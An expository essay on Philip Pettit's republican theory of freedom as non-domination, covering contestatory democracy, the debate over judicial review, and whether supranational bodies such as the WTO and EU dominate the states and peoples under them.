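# Republican non-domination and contestability as standards for supranational authority

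## What freedom as non-domination means

In present-day political philosophy, republicanism is a theory of freedom which holds that people are unfree whenever they live under a power they do not control, even if whoever holds that power treats them well. The name has little to do with the American political party or the absence of kings. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop the theory, building on historical research by Quentin Skinner. Writers often call the theory neo-republicanism or civic republicanism to distinguish it from the older tradition on which both men draw.

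Most republican theory developed around relations within a single state, such as those between master and slave, employer and worker, or government and citizen. Decisions now also come from courts, councils and agencies that no single country runs. Republicans have therefore had to ask when such a body dominates the people under it and what could give it the right to rule. The answers to both questions depend on what domination means.

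### Interference and domination

Republicans argue against the view of freedom in Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, from positive liberty, which consists in self-mastery. A gambler whom nobody forces to the table has negative liberty, but if he gambles while wishing he did not want to, he lacks positive liberty. Berlin distrusted the positive idea because it lets a ruler coerce people and then tell them that this is what they "really" wanted. Republicans share his distrust, and their own idea of freedom is also negative, since it does not require self-mastery. They disagree with Berlin about what must be absent for people to be free, which for them is domination rather than interference.

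Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. A party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering, and the power to interfere is domination only if it can be used arbitrarily. Because the definition concerns certain choices, domination comes in degrees. An employer may have a hold over what a worker dares to say in public but none over how she worships. For Pettit, the dominating party is a person, a group or an institution, although other theorists also find domination in markets and social positions that nobody controls.

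The stock example is the slave of a kind master. The law lets the master treat his slaves as he pleases, even whip them, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, they have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out two further consequences that are harder to accept. The kind master's slaves must be freer than a brutal master's, and a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods and avoiding trouble must be gaining freedom. Republicans reply that he gains only comfort, because laws and customs still let his owner treat him however the owner likes, and that is what makes him a slave. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave himself, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Some critics answer that a power nobody uses leaves its subjects insecure rather than unfree.

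The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. Suppose an empire denies its colonists all political rights but hardly governs them. They rebel, win independence and set up a government that passes far more laws than the empire had. Anyone who measures freedom by non-interference must conclude that they have become less free. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, was concerned instead with England's power over them. He argued that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

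Berlin pictured freedom as a row of open doors. In *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), an interview published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door if he chose. He also points out Berlin's concession that the subjects of a restrained and benevolent despot might enjoy more non-interference than the citizens of a democracy. Berlin still supported democracy, but he had to defend it by appeal to values other than freedom.

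Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a drinker asks her husband to hide the whisky but keeps the right to call the arrangement off. When he refuses her a glass that evening, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms. In Pettit's 2012 version, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. She cannot get the keys back at once, but she still controls Bob's interference, because he has to answer to her for how he uses the keys and she can end his power with a day's notice. If he began to decide for himself when she deserved a drink, the same interference would be domination.

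Republicans want the state to stand to its citizens roughly as Bob stands to Andrea. A law that citizens control can then restrain them without making them less free, and it may make them freer if it curbs the power of employers, creditors or husbands. Defenders of freedom as non-interference can also explain how laws liberate, though Pettit has denied this. As *Freedom and Actual Interference*, a paper critical of him, points out, a law may interfere with some actions but prevent greater interference overall, much as a painful treatment can reduce total pain. But as far as freedom goes, defenders of non-interference still have no reason to prefer a protective law that citizens control to the identical law from a reliable despot.

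The idea of freedom as non-domination goes back to Rome. Roman law divided free persons from slaves, and Roman writers held that a slave whose master never interfered was still subject to *dominatio*. The idea recurs in Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and the American revolutionaries. Pettit credits Jeremy Bentham with displacing it in the late eighteenth century by equating freedom with the absence of interference, however insecure that absence.

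Skinner's studies of Machiavelli and other republican authors brought the older idea back into discussion from the 1980s, and Pettit has acknowledged how deeply they influenced him. Skinner was also correcting historians such as John Pocock, who had found in the same authors an Aristotelian ideal of the good life centred on active citizenship. Skinner and Pettit treat political participation as a means of protecting people from masters. The difference matters a good deal above the state, because no global body could respect republican freedom if it required the world's population to share the civic life of a Greek city.

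### When power is arbitrary

In everyday English, "arbitrary" suggests whim or randomness. Republicans need another sense, because a slave who learns to predict his master is no freer for it. The word cannot simply mean "discretionary" either. The United States Congress leaves many decisions to the Federal Reserve, and few people would say this makes them less free, so long as the bank must answer for how it pursues publicly known goals. Most republicans also do not use "arbitrary" to mean "unjust", because every political wrong would then be a loss of freedom and the word would no longer identify anything in particular.

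On Pettit's 1997 account, power is not arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the avowed interests of the people under it, meaning those they acknowledge as their own. A master who serves his slaves' interests out of affection still has arbitrary power, because nothing forces him to. A ruler who serves the interests that people would have if they were wiser also has arbitrary power, because those are not the interests they avow. This rules out the kind of paternalism that worried Berlin.

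By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had replaced the term "arbitrary power" with "uncontrolled power". On this account, power dominates people unless they control it, directly or through others. For a state, he requires that citizens share equally in that control, which they may exercise by choosing who governs (authorial control) or by challenging government decisions (editorial control). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the new term as a clearer label for the same view. Other philosophers think the two terms express different accounts, and some of them think the earlier one is correct.

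In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, the political theorist Frank Lovett departs from the prevailing conception of arbitrariness. He argues that power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it, even when circumstances change. This view is close to the traditional ideal of the rule of law, but extends it to private as well as public relations.

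The same ruler's power can be arbitrary on one of these accounts and not on another. For example, an empire might send a governor to run a distant colony under a published code that independent courts enforce against her, while the colonists have no say in what the code contains. Her power is not arbitrary by Lovett's standard, but it plainly is by the standard of popular control. On the interest-tracking view, her power is not arbitrary if some rival institution forces the drafters of the code to follow the interests that the colonists avow, but it is arbitrary if the drafters do so out of kindness. If the governor were replaced by an assembly in which every colonist has an equal vote and which rewrites the law each morning, the colonists would control it as far as any people controls its government, but they would no longer live under known and stable rules.

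Each account also has a weakness. A published and faithfully enforced code may reserve the worst work for one caste, yet involve no domination by Lovett's standard alone. It seems possible for an institution to track people's interests without giving them any say, which would make it resemble a well-supervised master. Popular control avoids both problems, but it is hard for any institution to achieve, and it may be unclear what an equal share of control amounts to for a permanent minority. The choice between the three accounts has large consequences for bodies above the state. An international agency with a clear charter and a strict court could meet Lovett's standard even if nobody voted for it or complained to it. It would have to be a very different body to meet Pettit's later standard of popular control.

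No society can remove all the power that some people hold over others, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look others in the eye, including those richer and more influential than they are, without reason for fear or deference. The test concerns how well people are protected, not how brave they are. A reckless slave who stares his owner down still has every reason to be afraid, and a shy citizen may lower her eyes before a minister who can do nothing to her. Each person must also have about as much protection as the others.

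### Justice, legitimacy and obedience

*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) distinguishes whether a power dominates nobody from whether its decisions are good and whether everyone must obey it. Justice, in its social sense, concerns the relations that a state sets up among its citizens, such as who owns what and who may do what to whom. Legitimacy concerns whether the way the state exercises its power over those citizens is morally justified. A state can be legitimate without being fully just, and it can impose a broadly just order without being legitimate.

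Pettit holds that a legitimate state must not impose an independent will on its citizens. It avoids doing so when they share equally in controlling what it does in their name. Good results and expert, virtuous officials are not enough, since a kind master could offer the same. Legitimacy is therefore a matter of degree, because control can be more or less effective and more or less equally shared.

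The duty to obey the law is a separate matter. Many philosophers hold that citizens of a legitimate state ought, other things being equal, to obey its laws. Pettit thinks the reason to obey lies in the laws themselves, in their fairness and in how they let people know what to expect of one another. He points to foreign residents, who have to obey local law as much as citizens do, although they are formally free to leave and so are not under the state's monopoly of power in the same sense. If fairness and coordination explain the duty in their case, they probably explain it for citizens too. Even a legitimate state can pass a law so unfair that nobody is obliged to obey it.

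A state's legitimacy obliges people who contest its decisions to do so within the system, by votes, lawsuits, press campaigns or demonstrations, and not by trying to overthrow it. Pettit counts civil disobedience as contestation within the system, because someone who breaks a law in public and accepts the punishment opposes the law but acknowledges the state's right to punish. Under an illegitimate regime, people may try to replace the whole order, provided that this would not harm others too much.

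When the scheme is applied to international bodies, a legitimate body may make and enforce rules, and governments or people who object should work through its channels rather than try to wreck it. They need not think its rules wise, and they may sometimes be right to disobey one.

### Authority above the state

A supranational authority is a body above the state whose decisions bind states or people without needing each state's consent every time. The European Union is the clearest case. Its member states joined voluntarily by treaty, but its regulations apply directly in all of them, and governments in its Council can adopt most laws by a qualified majority. A government that votes against a regulation is still bound by it, and so are its citizens.

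In ordinary cooperation, by contrast, states do not give anyone the power to decide for them. Two countries that share a fishing ground may agree on a yearly catch limit. The limit binds both, but each accepted it, and even if fish stocks fall, it changes only when both agree again. Many international organisations fall in between because they require unanimity for some decisions but not others. Such a body may be supranational in one part of its work and a meeting place for governments in the rest.

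A body that can decide over a state's objection exposes that state to the kind of subjection that citizens have reason to fear from governments. Pettit's 2010 chapter *Legitimate International Institutions* starts from the idea that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps to make a state legitimate in relation to its citizens, and Pettit asks what could do the same for an agency in relation to states. His 2016 article *The Globalized Republican Ideal* sets out the aim that no state should dominate its own members, and that no people, as a body, should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

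## Contestation and voting as ways for people to control power

Answering Pettit's question about international agencies requires an account of how people control power, which republicans have developed mainly for the state. Even those who make popular control the test disagree about whether voting gives citizens enough control, and about whether courts, tribunals and protests increase or reduce that control.

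*The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), a seminar handout by Pettit, defines democracy by its goal, which is to give citizens an adequate and equal degree of control over government. Elections are one means to that goal and may serve it well or badly. Many political scientists instead define democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. Pettit objects that the word acquired this purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century. The Greeks counted Athens as a model democracy, although the Athenians held few elections and their assembly could not remake the laws.

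### Equal votes without control

Suppose a polity of 100 adults settles everything by majority vote. Eighty speak one language and twenty speak another, and on every question that divides the two groups, the eighty vote together. They win 80 to 20 on where to build five clinics, which language the schools should use and how to divide the road budget. Nobody has rigged the votes, and every ballot counts equally, but the outcomes would be the same if the twenty stayed at home. To win, the twenty would have to persuade 31 of the eighty to vote with them, so they get what they want only when a large part of the group that rules them allows it.

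A small minority can still have influence when the majority is divided. In another polity of 100, the majority of 80 splits 45 to 35 over the clinics, and the minority of 20 joins the 35 to win by 55 to 45. The minority may lose the vote on schools the following week. But because other factions need its votes, it can bargain, and politicians have a reason to listen to it even on questions it loses.

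Pettit calls a group like the twenty in the first polity a sticky minority. The legal philosopher John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the majority consistently outvotes such a group, and that the usual examples are religious or ethnic minorities. The eighty may be considerate people who put two of the clinics where the twenty live. But if nothing forces the eighty to do this, the twenty are in much the same position as the slaves of a kind master.

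Elections also leave some power unchecked for reasons that have nothing to do with a solid majority. Voters judge a government every few years and on its whole record, so insiders with office, money or connections can slip a favour into a tax bill and expect few people to notice. Politicians also have a personal stake in some of their decisions. Those who draw electoral boundaries have a motive to favour their own party, and a government that sets interest rates will find it hard to ignore voters who want them low. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that good deliberation requires taking some decisions out of the hands of elected politicians, and that this is compatible with democracy.

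### Authors and editors

Pettit set out his remedy in *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), a chapter in a volume edited by Ian Shapiro and Stephen Macedo, and recast it in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002). The remedy rests on his view that democracy should make government act on public reasons, whereas the most familiar view is that democracy lets a people impose its collective will. Public reasons are considerations that everyone in a society's debates accepts as relevant, even though people weigh them differently. In a debate about clinics, travel times and rates of illness are public reasons, but the wish of the eighty to have all the clinics for themselves is not.

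A government may overlook a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that they do not support, which he calls a false positive. Elections help against false negatives because rival parties look for proposals that people will welcome. They do much less against false positives, so people must also be able to challenge a decision, with some prospect of success, by arguing that public reasons do not support it.

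Pettit compares the people to the author of the law when they vote together, and individuals and groups to its editors when they contest it. A newspaper editor has interventional control when she rejects or rewrites articles. She has inhibitory control when writers censor themselves because they know what she will not accept. She has virtual control even when a writer gives her no thought and she changes nothing, because the article appears only if she lets it through. Citizens who can contest decisions effectively have all three kinds of control over their government. A decision that nobody challenges may therefore still be under their control, provided that they could have challenged it.

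Pettit's 2000 chapter divides the means of contestation into procedural, consultative and appellate ones. Suppose the government of the eighty plans to put all five clinics in their own district. Procedural means are rules that bind the government while it decides. It may have to publish its reasons, apply the same criteria to every district, get the plan through two chambers, or leave the choice of sites to an independent board. Consultative means require it to hear people before it decides, for instance at public hearings on a draft plan. Appellate means let a resident of the other district challenge the decision afterwards before a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies). The government ought to lose such a challenge if its only justification is that its own voters wanted the clinics.

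Pettit adds less formal channels, including opposition parties, newspapers, campaigning organisations and street protest. He also says that contestation by argument can work only if people share a stock of public reasons, can find out what the government is doing and why, and trust the bodies that hear complaints to be impartial.

Pettit also thinks there must be a government that acts for reasons, so he opposes rule by referendum. Suppose three residents of a town vote on three linked propositions about a flood wall, and the majority decides each one.

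| | The river will flood | If the river will flood, the town should build a wall | The town should build a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | No | No |
| Resident B | No | Yes | No |
| Resident C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A town that votes separately on each question can decide that the river will flood, that a flood would justify a wall, and that it should not build one, even if every resident's own views are consistent. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can rule out such results if it accepts every possible combination of individual judgments and treats all voters alike and all propositions alike. Someone whose house stands by the river then has nobody to argue with, because no one in the town holds that contradictory set of views. A parliament can notice the contradiction and vote again, or follow an agreed rule for resolving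 it. An electorate of millions cannot easily do either, so Pettit would use referendums only occasionally and rely on representatives, whose decisions people can question. This argument counts against a stream of separate referendums, but it does not show that an occasional referendum on a single well-defined question is irrational.

### Influence, direction and bad luck

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit builds these ideas into a general account of popular control. The chapter *Democratic control* divides control into influence and direction. A passenger who lurches about in a rowing boat, for example, influences its course but does not direct it. To control their government, people must have influence over it, and that influence must push it in a direction acceptable to them, or to those of them who are willing to live on equal terms with others.

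Pettit requires citizens' influence to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. It is individualized if each citizen has an equal share in it, so that it does not belong merely to "the people" as a mass. The twenty lack such a share because they have no part in the majority's influence. Influence is unconditioned if it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or of anyone else. If a minister may close a newspaper whenever she likes, its readers have influence only as long as she lets it stay open. Pettit therefore relies on citizens being ready to resist a government that oversteps its limits, and on governments knowing that they are ready.

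Influence is efficacious if it is strong enough to prevent officials from imposing a will of their own. Pettit's test is whether people who dislike a decision have reason to think it was just tough luck that it went against them. Suppose a government builds a prison next to a village. The villagers can put this down to tough luck if officials compared the possible sites by published criteria, heard objections from each, and might as easily have chosen a place where the minister's supporters live. They cannot if every prison and rubbish dump of the past thirty years has gone to villages that speak their language. Since the test concerns what the villagers have reason to think, neither their resentment nor their acceptance settles whether they are dominated.

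The test makes sense only for decisions made in a system in which the losers share control and go on sharing it. If a polity chose its slaves by a fair lottery, the losers could blame bad luck, but they would then live under masters they did not control. The test is also hard to apply to the cases that matter most. The government of the eighty may give respectable reasons for each clinic, school and road, and the twenty may still lose every time. Somebody has to decide whether the twenty are unlucky or the system is biased against them, and Pettit's republican critics do not think a court should have that power.

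### The objection from the last word

The political theorist Richard Bellamy also draws on the republican tradition in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), but takes the opposite view of courts. He argues that majority rule and open elections between competing parties are enough to uphold rights and the rule of law, and do so better than constitutional courts. He considers judicial review, which lets judges set aside laws they find unconstitutional, a form of arbitrary rule because the judges are not accountable to the people.

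Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006). People who care about rights still disagree, in good faith, about what rights require, for example over abortion or the limits of free speech. Judges disagree about these things too, and they also settle their disagreements by voting, so five of them may defeat four. A court therefore replaces the votes of millions of citizens, or of their elected representatives, with the votes of a handful of judges. Majority rule among citizens at least gives each person's view the same weight.

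Bellamy also argues that politicians have a reason to treat people with respect that judges lack. Politicians have to assemble majorities, which in a diverse society are usually coalitions of smaller groups, so a party may need the support of those people next year. Republicans can take this argument further with their own example of the kind master. If the twenty win in court, they owe the clinic to the judges' opinions, and new judges may hold other opinions, so the twenty would have exchanged one power they do not control for another.

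Waldron limits his case for majority voting to societies with legislatures in good working order and a general commitment to rights, and he regards pervasive prejudice against a group as a sign that a society does not meet those conditions. The polity of the eighty and the twenty may therefore fall outside his argument. But this is a large concession, because many actual states have a group that others shut out in this way.

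Pettit replies that his theory does not require American-style courts. In the 2002 paper he leaves open whether a country should have a written constitution or any judicial review, since only evidence can show which arrangements best keep government to public reasons. This protects the general case for contestation but does not defend the institution that Bellamy and Waldron attack.

The legal scholar Tom Hickey defends judicial review. In *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* (2022), he argues that its supporters need not believe that judges know best. They may think that it makes a state's authority more legitimate, whether or not it leads to more just laws. Replying to Bellamy elsewhere, Hickey also denies that courts compete with legislatures to write laws. He describes politics as working over both the short and the long term, and regards judicial review as part of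 it. Pettit opposes electing judges, because elections could give them a motive to please voters instead of interpreting the law faithfully. He would have them appointed through transparent procedures that give them a definite brief and subject them to checks. He also thinks the constitution they apply should be under popular control, ideally through a supermajority that rival parts of society have to join, so that no single group can capture it.

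Despite these replies, the last-word objection still holds against courts whose rulings can be reversed only by a constitutional amendment that is almost impossible to pass. Choosing judges carefully does not give citizens control over them, just as choosing a colony's governor carefully does not give the colonists control over her. The objection is much weaker against courts that can make a government answer for its decisions but cannot permanently overrule it. British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. Canada's constitution lets legislatures shield a law from some of its rights provisions for renewable five-year periods.

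Elected majorities are open to the same objection. Somebody must have the last word, and in a polity that always divides 80 to 20, giving it to the majority leaves the minority under a power that they do not control. Equal votes give the minority an equal place in the procedure, and it would be an insult to deny them that. But Bellamy's and Waldron's arguments require equal votes to give people equal control, which they do not do in such a polity.

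Pettit's account also has a difficulty, because he thinks the prospect of public resistance ultimately keeps officials in check, and in this polity most of the public belongs to the eighty. A court will hesitate to protect the twenty if it fears public opinion, and if it does not, it can protect them but nobody has much control over it. The most promising solution is to divide the editing among several bodies, including some that the twenty help choose and some that do not depend on the eighty at all.

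Pettit gives the example of Tasmania, which kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals until the mid-1990s, after the rest of Australia had dropped such laws, and whose politicians appeared to have majority support. Because the federal government had signed a United Nations convention that prohibited the discrimination, it had the legal power to overrule Tasmania. Pettit counts the outcome as a gain for contestation against a tyrannical majority. But voting also played a part, because the federal authorities that overruled Tasmania represented the whole Australian electorate, in which the Tasmanian majority was a small minority.

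### Who can afford to contest

Other critics worry more about who gets heard than about who makes the final decision. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political theorist John McCormick presents Machiavelli as an ally of ordinary people against the rich and accuses much of modern republicanism of siding with elites. Courts and commissions draw their members from the educated and well-off, who also know best how to use them. Nadia Urbinati, in "Unpolitical Democracy" (2010), objects to giving decisions to supposedly impartial bodies because this devalues the politics in which citizens take part as equals. Votes are the only political resource that everyone has in equal amounts, so money, spare time and legal skill matter more when a decision moves from an election to a hearing. White (2014), who discusses both Pettit and McCormick, argues that capitalist societies always face a risk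 of oligarchy and that democracy needs robust institutions to counter it.

The political scientist Roland Axtmann traces the problem to the earlier thinkers Pettit draws on. In *Freedom and Political Form* (2019), he notes that Milton excluded "the rabble" from the people, that Harrington wanted a good aristocracy to manage debate, and that several framers of the American constitution complained of too much democracy. He concludes that Pettit has removed the people from democratic theory as an actor able to transform society. These origins prove little by themselves, since poor people can now use a device that rich men once designed against them. Axtmann's conclusion is harder to dismiss, because people who contest decisions act as editors, responding to what others have written, and changing the whole order of property or work takes more than that.

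Pettit's institutions may also fall short of his own standards. The conference paper *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that equal influence would require avoiding certain electoral systems and lowering the social and economic barriers that keep people out of legislatures. It also argues that elected legislators have a latent power over other citizens, and that Pettit overlooks this power when he describes influence as unconditioned.

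Pettit acknowledges that public consultations are often vulnerable to unbalanced influence from lobbies, and suggests replacing some of them with the deliberative opinion polls that James Fishkin has proposed. Organisers of these polls choose a random sample of people, let them study and discuss an issue, and record their informed views. Pettit also points to campaigning organisations, which can take up a cause for people who could not pursue it themselves, and to inspectorates and auditors that act without waiting for a complaint.

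These replies work to different degrees. The critics are right that a system that does nothing until someone files a well-drafted appeal will favour people with lawyers, and campaigning organisations correct this only for the causes they adopt. An inspector who visits every care home, or a panel chosen by lot, does not depend on the wealth of those it protects. McCormick's remedy is of this type. He proposes a tribunate of 51 citizens, chosen by lot with the wealthy excluded, who could veto one federal statute, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during a one-year term. This is still editorial control, so on this point McCormick disagrees with Pettit less about whether there should be editors than about who they should be. Money also buys influence in elections, so a fair comparison of contestation and voting has to consider how both hearings and campaigns work in practice.

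### Editing without an electorate

Citizens of a state can have both voting and contestation, so republicans can argue about the right mix. Pettit says that elections may not select the best rulers, but he keeps them partly because they commit everyone to the freedoms of information, speech and association that contestation requires. Above the state there is usually no common electorate, and most people who run international bodies are appointees.

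Pettit admitted in 2002 that the lack of elections to international bodies would be a very serious defect if democracy consisted only of elections. A government's right to withdraw would not cure it, because leaving can be so damaging that it is not a real option. But he thought that elections mattered less above the state than within it, because governments have every reason to look for ventures that benefit them all, and officials serve limited terms, so no clique can easily entrench itself. When governments set up a body, they can also insist that it have a clear brief, work in the open and give complaints an impartial hearing. They are better placed than the citizens of a state to get these terms, because they are fewer and have more means of persuasion. His condition was that no country or group of countries should dominate the body.

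In this argument, governments act as authors, while people and their organisations act as editors. Its weakness is that editors can reject a proposal but cannot make one. If powerful governments never put the debts of poor countries on a body's agenda, there is no decision for anyone to appeal against. This is a false negative, the kind of failure that Pettit relies on elections to guard against within the state.

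Pettit also cites evidence that public pressure can set a political agenda. The historian Oliver MacDonagh found that Victorian reforms of factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children came from scandals rather than the election of reforming politicians. Newspapers exposed an abuse, the public was outraged, and the government acted because it feared seeming unresponsive. Campaigns have pushed international bodies similarly. But unlike a Victorian government, which faced its angry public at home, the officials of a global agency may never meet the people their decisions affect most.

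Terry Macdonald, in *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, distinguishes the participants in a powerful body, who help to authorise it or make its decisions, from those who are subject to it. A citizen of a well-run democracy is both. Macdonald takes the republican ideal to require that people participate in such bodies as far as possible. Someone who can only complain about a global agency's decisions is better protected than someone who cannot, but is still mainly its subject. If her government helps to set the agency's agenda, she may be a participant through it, but only if she and her fellow citizens control that government and it does not have to defer to other governments.

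## The case for an order of free states

Protecting citizens may not require a world democracy if they can take part in global bodies through governments they control. Republicans can instead try to make every state a free state, meaning one that its citizens control and no outside power dominates, and keep global bodies under the joint control of those states. Pettit has worked out the fullest version of this programme, which he calls a republican law of peoples. It draws on the early modern republican view that people can be free only in a free state. According to Dorothea Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016), Quentin Skinner regards this link between personal freedom, domestic institutions and foreign relations as perhaps the most important thing the tradition can offer political philosophy today.

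### Why a state's freedom matters

Since a state is a corporate body, Pettit objects to its domination only because of the effect on its citizens. Suppose the voters of a small country control their government perfectly and elect a party that promises to pay nurses more. A foreign bank that holds most of the country's debt could ruin its credit, so the ministers ask the bank before they act. Even if the bank has no objection, the nurses get their raise only with its permission. The voters still control the ministers, but the ministers can choose only within limits set by a bank the voters do not control. Limits that the state endorses, for example by signing a treaty, do not have this effect.

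A state's freedom, like a person's, cannot mean doing whatever it likes. Pettit therefore proposes a set of "sovereign liberties", choices that every people can make at the same time as every other, under the protection of an international order. They would not include interfering with other peoples (except perhaps in retaliation), emptying a shared fishing ground, or oppressing one's own population. They would be much narrower than the freedom that European princes claimed after the treaties of Westphalia in 1648, when a ruler could do more or less as he wished within his borders. An order of free states therefore needs a good deal of international law to define and protect these liberties.

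Pettit expects the list of sovereign liberties to emerge only from long debate and compromise. Until it does, his theory cannot settle many of the disputes that states have. For example, a government that subsidises its steel mills may put foreign steelworkers out of work. Without the list, his theory cannot determine whether the subsidy is a sovereign liberty or an interference with another people.

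To judge how much protection states need, Pettit offers a "straight-talk test" as a counterpart to the eyeball test for individuals. Peoples are free in relation to one another if their representatives can deal frankly, so that none has to beg and none is entitled to give orders. He admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is also harder to apply, because diplomats are polite to their equals too, so their politeness is not evidence of subordination.

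### Who the members are

Judging whether an international body dominates its members requires knowing who the members are. Pettit's 2010 chapter calls this the membership problem and considers three candidates. If the members are individuals, every person on earth must share equally in controlling the body, and it begins to look like a world state. If they are states of every kind, a dictator has the same claim to protection as an elected government, even though he speaks for people who have no control over him. If only legitimate states are members, the people who live under illegitimate ones seem to be left out.

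Pettit gives the international order two tasks. It must deal with legitimate states without dominating them, because dominating a state that its citizens control means dominating the citizens. It must also look after people whose states are not legitimate, and Pettit is willing to applaud some uses of dominating control over such a state if they serve the people living under it. He says it would be "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive or collapsed state as an ideal, since that could license mass murder.

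Gädeke points out that John Rawls's liberal theory in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) has the same two-tier structure, with full members and others. Much then depends on which states belong to the upper tier. Pettit calls a state representative if its people control it through elections, contestation and similar means. Oppressive states that deny people this control do not qualify, and neither do states too weak to provide basic services. But he allows that an effective, non-oppressive government that is not democratic may still represent its people in an "indicative" sense, meaning roughly that its decisions are a fair sign of what theirs would be. This makes the theory easier to apply to the actual world, but it fits poorly with the rest of his republicanism, because a ruler whose decisions happen to match his people's wishes resembles a kind master.

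Pettit also limits what outsiders may do for people under bad governments. Aid and protection should aim to get the state working again, so that it does not remain dependent. Groups of states should provide this help, because a people that relies on a single benefactor comes under its power. And outsiders should intervene only on the basis of standards that states already recognise, such as established human rights. A regime may therefore be illegitimate enough that its own people are entitled to overthrow it, but not bad enough that foreigners may intervene.

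Pettit rejects a world state mainly because he does not think one could come about. Almost every state cares about the welfare of at least some of its members, and if it dissolved itself, another state would take over its territory. Only a joint agreement to abdicate would avoid this, which Pettit considers highly unlikely. This argument shows that a world state is improbable, not that it would dominate people, and Pettit acknowledges that the republican ideal might be better satisfied under a world state, or in a world without states.

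Other republicans give reasons that would apply even if a world state were possible. Miriam Ronzoni, in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024), starts from the premise that everyone has a claim against everyone else not to be dominated. She argues that republics of limited size are the best way to meet this claim. Citizens need to be able to see how decisions are made, be close enough to power to control it, and care enough to keep watch on it. A distant world government would meet none of these conditions, and neither would a tangle of overlapping global agencies. She accepts that there is no special reason to keep today's borders where they are, and wants open procedures for redrawing them when people democratically ask for it.

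*A normative foundation for statism* rejects this kind of argument as too weak because it depends on contingent features of states and the global order. The paper instead grounds the special place of the state in the nature of sovereign authority, which acts on people directly. It concludes that only membership in a state-like polity gives people a claim to political and economic equality with one another. But whether a body has direct authority is also contingent. The European Union already has a good deal of it through its regulations, although national officials mostly enforce them, and a global agency could acquire similar powers. The contingent argument at least makes clear what would change its conclusion, namely evidence that people can monitor large institutions as effectively as small ones.

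### Why the right to leave is not enough

States join most international bodies by treaty and can usually leave them, but the right to leave may not protect them from domination. The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks of a legitimate international order as a voluntary association of states, but Pettit had already doubted in 2002 that a right to leave gives states enough control. His 2010 chapter uses the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example. The WTO makes and enforces trade rules, and its members must generally offer one another the best terms they give to anyone. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but it would then lose its claim to those terms in nearly all its export markets, and few governments could justify that to their voters.

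Andrea, who can get back the keys to her alcohol cupboard on a day's notice, controls Bob through her right to end the arrangement, but she loses nothing by ending it. Suppose that leaving a trade body would cost one country 10 per cent of its national income and another 1 per cent. The body could impose rules that cost the first country 9 per cent, and that country would still do better to stay. The second would have reason to leave as soon as the rules cost it more than 1 per cent. A right to leave therefore protects states only against treatment worse than being outside, and it gives the least protection to the states that would lose most from leaving.

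The right to leave also makes strong states stronger. A country that could manage on its own can win concessions by threatening to leave, while a poor country that depends on exports would win none with the same threat. Britain's exit from the European Union and several governments' recent exits from global bodies show that those governments could leave, not that the right to leave protects other states.

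### Terms that everyone can accept

In place of exit, Pettit relies on what he calls global public reasons, an international counterpart of the public reasons he wants governments to act on at home. A delegate who wants other countries to accept a rule cannot say only that it would suit her own. So as governments argue, they build up a stock of considerations they all recognise, such as fair treatment, public health or the value of keeping agreements. An international body's officials then have to act within these reasons, and governments, campaigners and journalists can object when they do not.

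Pettit hopes that these shared terms rule out some proposals altogether, because nobody could defend them openly. His example is a memo that Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed in December 1991. According to the memo, the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries, because illness and early death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low. The memo leaked and caused an outcry, and Summers described the passage as ironic. No delegate at the Bank could have seriously defended the idea to representatives of the countries that would receive the waste.

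The memo is good evidence that some arguments cannot survive publicity, but weaker evidence that public reasons control what international bodies do. The suggestion never became a formal proposal, so nobody can know whether the Bank would otherwise have adopted it, and outsiders heard of it only because someone leaked it. Polluting industries may also move to poor countries because wages there are low and regulations weak, without anyone having to defend the result. A government that wants something indefensible can often find a respectable reason for it. For example, a rich country that keeps out cheap food to please its farmers will say it is protecting consumers' health.

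### Strong states and weak states

The rich country's excuse leads to what Pettit calls the imbalance problem. Even if every government accepts the same terms of argument, some are powerful enough to ignore them. A large economy can promise aid to a small country whose vote it needs, or hint that it may obstruct that country's exports at the border. It may not need to do either, because if the small country's delegates know what could happen, they will be careful about what they propose.

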